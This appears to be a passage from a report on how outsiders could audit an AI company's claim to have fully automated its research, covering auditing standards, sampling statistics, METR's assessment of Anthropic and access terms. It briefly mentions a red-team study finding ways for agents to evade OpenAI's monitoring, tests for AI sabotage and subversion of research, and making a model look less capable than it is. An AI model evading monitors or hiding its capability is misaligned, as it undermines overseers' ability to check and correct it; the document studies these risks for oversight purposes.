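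People could limit the pace for a similar reason. Anthropic has already found that code review and human attention slow its agents down. If a committee meets once a week to decide which results justify a large training run, faster agents will mostly lengthen the queue of results awaiting a decision. Automating that decision might then speed research up enormously, or only slightly if research soon reaches another limit. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the following year.

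### Data that would separate the causes

| Cause of faster progress | What it changes | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Companies train larger models with the same methods | The training compute behind each point on the loss curve |
| More research compute | Researchers can test more ideas | Monthly compute for experiments, separate from final training runs and customer use |
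| Better data | The same methods learn more from the same compute | Results from the old methods with the new data |
| Better human ideas | Training methods improve | A dated record of who proposed each change, and how much worse the model is without it |
| AI labour | The same staff produce more ideas, code and tests | The same record, and a comparison of similar teams with and without agents |

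OpenAI's curve provides none of these. Raschka wants the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform with the previous year's compute, since that isolates the improvement in the methods.

Retraining models can separate the effects of compute, data and methods, but it can't show who invented a method. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model during training) would produce the same loss whether a person or an AI agent thought of it. Distinguishing human ideas from AI labour therefore requires records of the research.

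The public entries in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, can help show where progress came from. They all run on the same eight chips, so extra hardware can't explain the gains. METR's *Notes* describes a project that sorted the contributions into human and AI ones. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* notes that an agent may have taken its idea from published work, that failed attempts don't appear, and that the model is tiny by frontier standards. A frontier company could avoid the last two problems by keeping the same kind of record for its own experiments, including the failures.

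### How much an acceleration should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer gives a 2% probability that a company has fully automated its research. The observer thinks a clear jump in pace would follow within six months with a probability of 60% if the company has done so and 15% if it hasn't. After seeing a jump, the observer should put the probability of full automation at

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.15) ≈ 0.075

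or about 7.5%. If no jump comes, the same reasoning gives about 1%. The inputs are invented, but 15% is not obviously too high, given how often progress has sped up since 2024 while people were still involved.

A jump would be good evidence that AI does a large share of the work if it continued after any backlog should have run out, appeared on several unrelated measures, and came while compute, data and staff grew at their usual rates. It would be much weaker evidence of full automation, because people may still be making the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

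The absence of a jump is weak evidence against full automation, and it is even weaker if a company is short of compute, keeps its best models to itself, or is deliberately slowing down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss, they could keep discovering better methods without using them. A company could also make its model look less capable than it is by raising its loss. In an extreme case, a highly capable model that never produced the letter "Z" would have an infinite loss on ordinary text. Fully automated research could therefore continue while the loss stayed flat, and lifting the limit could produce a jump long after automation began.

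## How an auditor would test the claim

Only a company's own records can show who did its research, and the company decides which records to publish. Investors face the same problem with company accounts, so they rely on auditors, who see the underlying records and report whether the published figures are right. An audit of an automation claim could follow the same steps. Management would make a precise statement, and the auditor would set the criteria, gather and test evidence, and give a conclusion with a stated level of confidence.

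*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the general rules for auditing anything other than past financial results. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. Sustainability reports are getting their own standard, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. But the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no revision of ISAE 3000, so an auditor of an automation claim would still use it.

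### From an assertion to a conclusion

Auditors call management's statement an assertion. The assertion "Our research is now fully automated" is too vague to audit. An auditor could test one that specified the tasks, the period covered, the roles people kept and the criteria for success, but no leading company has made such an assertion.

Before accepting the job, the auditor must decide whether the criteria for judging the claim are suitable. Under ISAE 3000, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the people who will rely on the report. Criteria that count only typed instructions as human help are incomplete, because they leave out the work of a person who picks the best of a hundred runs. They are also not neutral if they let the company decide afterwards which interventions were "minor".

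The auditor must also expect to get the evidence. If nobody recorded who chose the experiments, the auditor should turn the job down.

Auditors ignore errors too small to matter to the report's readers. For company accounts, they usually set this limit as a sum of money, but human contributions have no such unit. The auditor would have to judge each contribution by its effect, if necessary by having the company repeat the run without it.

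ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider evidence against the claim as well as for it, and to ask managers whether they know of any deliberate misstatement. Managers must also confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information they know of. This confirmation is weak evidence, so the auditor checks it against the other evidence.

If the evidence is sound except in one area, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion that names the exception. If the assertion is badly wrong, the auditor gives an adverse conclusion. If too much evidence is missing, the auditor declines to give one. Suppose a company has lost two weeks of logs from a six-month project. In an audit of sales figures, a qualified conclusion might be enough. But when the claim is full automation, one idea from a human researcher during those two weeks could make the whole claim false, so the auditor should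 probably decline.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is how much confidence the auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. ISAE 3000 defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, AI systems did every task on the list without human contributions." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, which may consist mostly of questioning staff and looking for odd patterns, then states a conclusion in negative form, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that people contributed."

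Readers can easily read too much into a conclusion stated in the negative form. After three weeks of interviews, an auditor might have found no human contribution because there was none, or because three weeks was too short to find it. The auditor has to warn readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, but the company could still issue a press release saying "auditors confirm full automation".

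An auditor may give separate conclusions on different parts of the claim, with different levels of assurance. For example, an auditor might give reasonable assurance that the new model beats the old one and that the compute bills are accurate, but only limited assurance that no human helped. A reader should therefore check which level applies to each part.

### Why completeness is the hard part

To check that a company owns the trucks in its accounts, an auditor picks some from the list and goes to look at them. This check would never reveal a debt that the company left off its books. To find missing debts, the auditor has to start with bank letters or suppliers' invoices and check that each debt they show appears in the accounts.

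A company that claims full automation is claiming that no people intervened in the research. An auditor could verify every entry in the company's intervention log and still miss interventions that nobody logged. Under ISAE 3000, omissions count as misstatements, just as false entries do.

The auditor has to start from traces that human help leaves elsewhere, such as logins, invoices and calendars, and match them to the intervention log. If an engineer connected to the cluster for forty minutes at two in the morning, the log should include the reason. A missing entry is worse for the claim than a recorded, harmless intervention, because it means the log can't be relied on for anything else.

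*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking research results produced by AI, comes with the archived record of an example run by Claude Opus 5.5. The record contains the list of claims frozen for checking, the raw output of every tool, a ledger of events and a report on the dialogue between person and AI. A manifest holds a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file. An auditor could use such fingerprints to confirm that the files are unaltered, but not to detect communication that was never recorded, such as a phone call.

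Human help may leave no trace for an auditor to find, so a better approach is to restrict how people can help and then test the restrictions. A company could put the agents on a sealed network with a single logged channel for messages, and remove researchers' permission to change files. The auditor would then try to get an unlogged instruction through. If every attempt failed, the auditor could rely on a few barriers instead of on the memories and honesty of the whole staff.

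Auditors call barriers such as a sealed network internal controls. For reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires auditors to test whether these controls work when other procedures can't provide enough evidence, as is the case here. The auditor also has to arrive before the project starts, because a company that decides in September to claim that its spring project was fully automated can't go back and seal the network.

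### What the records can reveal

Staff chat may show where the instructions in an agent's transcript came from. An auditor could search the chat for ideas that later appeared in the agents' work.

A code history records the account name and time of each change. The name is weak evidence of who wrote the change, because an agent often works under the account of the engineer who started it, and a person can paste in an agent's code or edit it before submitting it.

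Access records are harder to falsify because computers create them automatically and the researchers usually don't control them. They show that somebody opened a file or entered a building, but not what the person did there. Approval records name the person who authorised a step, but they don't show whether that person read the proposal.

Contractor payments can reveal work the company bought from outsiders. An auditor would compare invoices from the period with the model's training data. But an invoice for "training data" may not mention the experts who wrote it, and there would be no invoices for work by unpaid academic collaborators.

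Computing bills include failed runs, so an auditor can compare the number of jobs billed with the number the company disclosed. A large gap would suggest that a person or program had selected among many more runs than the company disclosed.

Staff time, headcount and wage bills can show whether people were available to help, though not whether they did.

Chan and colleagues observe that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. All these records will therefore be very detailed about what a company's agents did but patchy about what its staff did, even though the claim of full automation depends on what the staff did.

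### Five metrics and their other explanations

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five come from experiments: AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons between AI alone and teams that include people, tests of whether monitoring would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and gains in compute efficiency. Two come from surveys, on productivity and on AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three track daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four cover the organisation's headcount, compute use, spending and permissions.

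An auditor of an automation claim would get the most from the metric for time and the four for the organisation.

| Metric | What full automation predicts | What else could produce the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | No hours spent on research, or on directing and correcting agents | Staff have moved to another project, or do their thinking away from the screen |
| Headcount | The research needs no researchers, so numbers may fall | A funding squeeze, a change of strategy, or a switch to contractors |
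| Distribution of compute | More compute goes to agents working inside the company | Weak customer demand, or agents that waste compute |
| Capital share of research spending | Wages for research fall to nothing, so compute's share rises | Larger training runs, or dearer chips |
| AI permissions | AI may take every research step without approval | The rules allow it, but people still step in |

Researchers' time is the most informative of the five because its value under full automation is known to be zero. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring it with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. But someone who spends ten minutes a week deciding which of the agents' results to pursue uses only about 0.4% of a 40-hour week, yet may be making the most important decisions in the project. The auditor should therefore examine what people did in the time they still spent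 on research before looking at the average.

Headcount can mislead an auditor both before and after full automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive while some steps still need people. A company one step short of full automation might therefore employ more researchers than ever, and it might keep them on as supervisors once the last step is automated.

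Chan and colleagues recommend comparing how much compute the company's own agents use with how much its customers use. If both double, the cause is probably the company's overall growth.

The capital share is

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute and keeps every researcher, the share rises to 8/9, or 89%, although people are doing the same work. The share also excludes labour that the company buys indirectly. For example, replacing staff with a data vendor's experts moves the cost from wages to purchases. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version that would count human labour anywhere in the supply chain. That version fits the claim better, but the auditor would need the suppliers' records too.

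Permission lists are more useful for refuting the claim than for supporting it. If a person must approve every large training run, the auditor knows which approvals to examine. If no approval is required, the list shows only that AI was allowed to act alone.

These metrics are least sensitive near full automation, where the auditor most needs them. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. The auditor may therefore be unable to use them to distinguish almost full automation from full automation.

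Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and they have reasons to overstate or understate how much of their research is automated. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring outside organisations to collect some of the data by a standard method.

### One intervention in a million decisions

Auditors can't read everything, so they normally examine a random sample. Suppose the agents' logs contain a million decisions, such as launching an experiment or dropping an idea. The auditor checks 3,000 at random and finds no human intervention in any of them.

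If people intervened in a share *p* of the decisions, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

An error rate just below 0.1%, which would be excellent for most audits, could still allow enough interventions to steer a research project. Out of a million, 0.1% is 1,000 interventions, or more than five a day for six months.

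Larger samples help slowly.

| Interventions among a million decisions | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

With a single intervention, the chance of finding it equals the share of decisions checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of them.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every intervention in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with about 2,000 interventions. The auditor also can't find interventions that are missing from the logs, however large the sample.

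An AI reviewer could read all one million decisions, which would remove the sampling error but add errors of its own. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have about 10,000 false alarms to examine. It might also miss human interventions, so the auditor would have to plant some and measure how many it missed.

### Checking the decisive moments

An auditor can test the claim more effectively by focusing on the decisions that matter most. In a model-building project, the auditor might examine every change to the research direction or to the measure of success, every very large training run, every rescue of a failing approach, and the choice of the final model.

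Suppose these come to 500 decisions, and somebody intervened exactly once in the whole project. If there is an 80% chance that the intervention was among the 500, checking all of them has an 80% chance of finding it, compared with 0.05% for a random sample of 500. However, the 80% is the auditor's judgement, and no statistical method can guarantee it.

An auditor could use Chan and colleagues' survey on high-stakes decisions as a questionnaire. Its questions cover whether AI produced the options for each decision, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to the existing sign-off process, so that staff answer while they still remember. An auditor would also ask what a person supplied.

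The auditor should also look for changes of approach that closely follow human access, since random sampling would almost never reveal them. For example, an agent might pursue one approach for three weeks, then switch to a better one an hour after a senior researcher opened its files. The timing may be a coincidence, but the auditor should find out why the agent switched.

A company that knows which decisions the auditor will check can help the agents at other times. For example, a researcher who adds the right paper to the agents' reading list may not need to intervene in the decision that follows. The auditor should keep the selection secret and add some random checks. Even then, targeted sampling only reduces the problem, because the auditor may not recognise a decisive moment that looks routine.

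### Asking staff to explain the work

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a way to test whether staff understand the work they approve. Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study its code, results and history. They would then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence.

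The staff may use AI to find and display material during the meeting, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for the main decisions. They need only a good familiarity with the results, and they don't have to explain more about the model's internals than the field knows. No one person has to know everything, but somebody in the team must be able to answer each important question. If the team fails, the company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until the team has gained the understanding it lacked. The company does not penalise individuals.

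Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits as a safety brake, on the principle that approval without understanding is meaningless. An auditor of an automation claim could use them to test whether human involvement is real or nominal. If a researcher approved 400 experiments but can't say why any of them was worth running, the approvals probably added little, and the company could reasonably argue that they shouldn't count against its claim.

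The company could fail this test even if people contributed to the research, because the person who understood the project may have left or because people made uninformed choices that still changed the result. It could also pass without any human contribution if a curious researcher studied the agents' work after they finished it.

Bodkin and colleagues guard against staff who pretend to understand by giving short notice and asking follow-up questions. But a company that wants to announce full automation might prefer its staff to pretend *not* to understand. If failing the audit would delay the company's own releases, that discourages feigned ignorance to some extent. An audit without binding consequences, such as the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, lacks this protection.

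A few random comprehension audits can detect widespread ignorance. If teams would fail on a quarter of their work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The auditor needs far fewer checks than in the search for interventions because the problem is common.

No company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of staff time.

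Some evidence suggests that human review is becoming less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, much as before. The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers read less carefully, because longer or cleaner code would also attract fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues also provide more direct, though anecdotal, evidence from inside a frontier company, quoting the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

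### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

ISAE 3000's two assurance levels don't specify how much access an auditor of an AI company needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for claims about safety and security. These levels also help estimate what an audit of an automation claim would miss.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What can escape |
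|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of the model, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between claims and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
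| 3, high | Several years; any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

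In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only Level 1 achievable immediately. They expected Level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and Levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

A Level 1 audit could check that a new model is better than the old one, but it would reveal very little about who built it. A Level 2 audit could refute many false claims, since routine human help would probably appear in the log samples or come up in interviews. It would only weakly support a true claim, because auditors at this level assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. They shouldn't assume that of a company with a great deal to gain from the announcement, so positive support requires at least Level 3.

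Even Level 4 fits the claim imperfectly. Many of its strongest tools verify chips and computation, because a hidden training run needs a lot of both. Since a human idea needs neither, auditors might prove that no secret run took place and still miss one sentence from a researcher that set the project's direction. Level 4's short-notice interviews and whistleblower rewards are better suited to finding hidden people, provided the company extends the rewards to reports of hidden human help. Brundage and colleagues propose the rewards for reports of theft or unaccounted compute.

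### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would add about 1% to the cost of the $540 million final training run in the earlier example.

The audit's other costs would probably exceed the fee. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors with the technical knowledge of subject experts, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. Sealing off a project also means refusing human help that would improve the model. If an engineer sees a fault that will waste a month of compute and isn't allowed to mention it, the company pays for that month. Few companies would accept this for their most important product, so a well-controlled audit is more likely on a project whose failure would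 do the company little harm.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because the most useful records are also among the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate data on compute and high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, since competitors could use it to infer a company's resources and strategy. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

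That arrangement can work for the evidence but not for the criteria, which ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to make available to the report's users. A company may keep its training recipe secret, but it must disclose how it defines a human contribution for the audit to be meaningful. Because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the auditor, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for Level 3 audits.

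Staff privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Any conversation might contain the decisive idea, so an auditor seeking a complete record would want to read private messages, record screens and track informal meetings such as lunches. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that time-tracking software alone could raise privacy concerns among employees. Heavy surveillance might also fail if people moved their conversations to places where nobody records them.

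A company can avoid much of this by monitoring the project's boundary instead of its employees. It would record every contact with the project's agents, files and machines, but not the rest of the working day. The auditor would hold the raw data, and managers would see only totals. Two researchers could still talk about the project over lunch without anyone knowing, but their conversation can't change the result unless they, or someone they tell, can get a message to the agents.

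## What outside assessors have been able to check inside AI companies

No leading company has claimed full automation, so no outsider has audited such a claim. The closest thing to such an audit is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Neither answer would show whether people were still needed, but the assessment is the best guide so far to what outsiders can establish with a company's cooperation.

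### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours, roughly what Bodkin and colleagues would spend on a pilot of 22 comprehension audits. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's results.

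Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The team therefore relied on records and on what people told it.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually date progress by public releases, but a model can help build its successor long before its release, and some models are never released.

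### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

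acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

The main analysis gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Difficulty has no natural unit, so an index that places the hardest tasks further apart gives higher scores to the recent models that solve them. With other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

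The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose the company's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

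The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the newer internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful reading of ambiguous data is unlikely to explain the result.

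### What Anthropic's staff said about the cause

METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October was subjective. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments had previously not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but that staff now tested many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR judged that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

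In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A calculation by Cotra shows that the poll result doesn't contradict the overall figure of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Like Tadepalli's model, the calculation combines labour with compute for experiments, but it gives the two equal weight:

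improvement in methods ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so doubling or tripling the pace of research takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

The figure of ten is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but this only weakly confirms it. Using Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour lowers the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4, and staff may have overestimated their own gains. Even if they were 12 times faster, they were still doing research, so it was not fully automated.

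### Evidence about full automation

The finding most relevant to full automation is that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could happen soon, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

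The finding agrees with Anthropic's automation index, which placed no work at full autonomy. It isn't fully independent of the index, because METR relied on the same company's records and staff. Still, 15 interviews are enough to show that people still do important research, since one well-documented example would prove it, though they could never show that nobody does.

Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets the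 threshold at a doubling, so the public statement could be literally true and still give readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In an earlier review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer in its risk report of February 2026. METR also thought the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

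Assessors can learn more by testing a company's systems than by reading about them. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, spent three weeks trying to evade the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. An audit of an automation claim would need the same kind of test to check whether people can give the systems instructions without those instructions being logged.

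### What the redactions removed

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

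According to Cotra, Anthropic removed a wide range of further evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the continuing progress. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration depends heavily on that analysis.

Readers can therefore examine the estimate from the benchmark index, see how much it changes under other assumptions, and compare it with the record of public models. But if they suspect that AI accounts for 40% or 95% of the acceleration, rather than the 80% METR gives, they have little evidence with which to challenge that figure. An outside expert on computer chips also cannot check whether METR overlooked a coming shortage.

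Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. Perhaps it does, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The missing passages might not all have made the conclusion more convincing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

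### The terms of access

Companies have used quite different terms for outside assessments, even within a few weeks.

| Arrangement | What assessors can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Publication as a whole, and redaction of any part |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, subject to refusals | Redaction of any non-public information |
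| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Under the first arrangement, Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But the review relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so METR could judge the company's argument without being able to check its facts.

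The October arrangement is much stronger. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, stresses that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. People who work in the office and can read internal messages are far more likely to notice who makes the research decisions than people who interview 15 colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

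How much METR's next report can disclose depends largely on what counts as a narrow redaction. The acceleration assessment began before the October announcement and gave Anthropic a very broad right to redact, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work. If Anthropic may still remove anything that could help a competitor, the next report could omit much the same evidence.

OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Each publishes independently within its scope. That scope matters for an automation claim because an assessor who studies a model's internals may never learn whether a person or an AI devised its training method. All four groups could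 therefore work inside OpenAI without any of them checking how far its research is automated.

Delays also matter more when research is fast. If a company progresses at twice its usual rate, a three-month delay leaves the public behind by what would usually be six months of progress.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it covers access to AI systems, data and documents but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who create the systems. Evaluators could therefore meet the standard without seeing most of the evidence about whether people or AI did the research.

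### Who chooses and supports the assessors

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have expertise and independence, which rules out owning its shares. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, which METR used mostly to analyse data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR similar support.

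Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from the job.

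The objection about authority is correct. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. METR depends on companies' goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships influenced the design of its pilot assessments, including an option for companies to make a "silent exit". If companies can leave an assessment quietly, the ones that stay may look better than the industry as a whole.

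The objection about personal ties is harder to judge. METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and said that the company understated its acceleration, which a captive assessor would not normally do. But outsiders see only the published criticisms, so they can't tell whether an assessor with no friends at the company would have criticised it more harshly or asked for different records.

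Both companies invite their own assessors, so either could favor people whose methods or interests suit it, without corrupting anyone. Governments could instead license private regulators and require companies to use them, a remedy that Bodkin and colleagues mention and Hadfield has proposed elsewhere with a co-author. Another remedy is to let a second team repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If a second group with no ties to METR got the same internal data and also arrived at about two, readers would have less need to trust either group.

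### What the law requires

All of this access is voluntary. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they still choose the terms.

Three state laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and it will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the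 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these duties requires companies to disclose how much of their research AI does. Automating the last research task is not in itself a safety incident, so a company would presumably not have to report it.

The laws could still produce some evidence indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Such a summary might discuss automated research, but it goes to the state, not the public. The law also forbids a company from making materially false statements about whether it is following its own framework. Since the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain thresholds for automated research, a company that knowingly denied reaching one could be breaking the law. However, the companies write those thresholds themselves, and each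 threshold could be reached while people were still contributing to the research.

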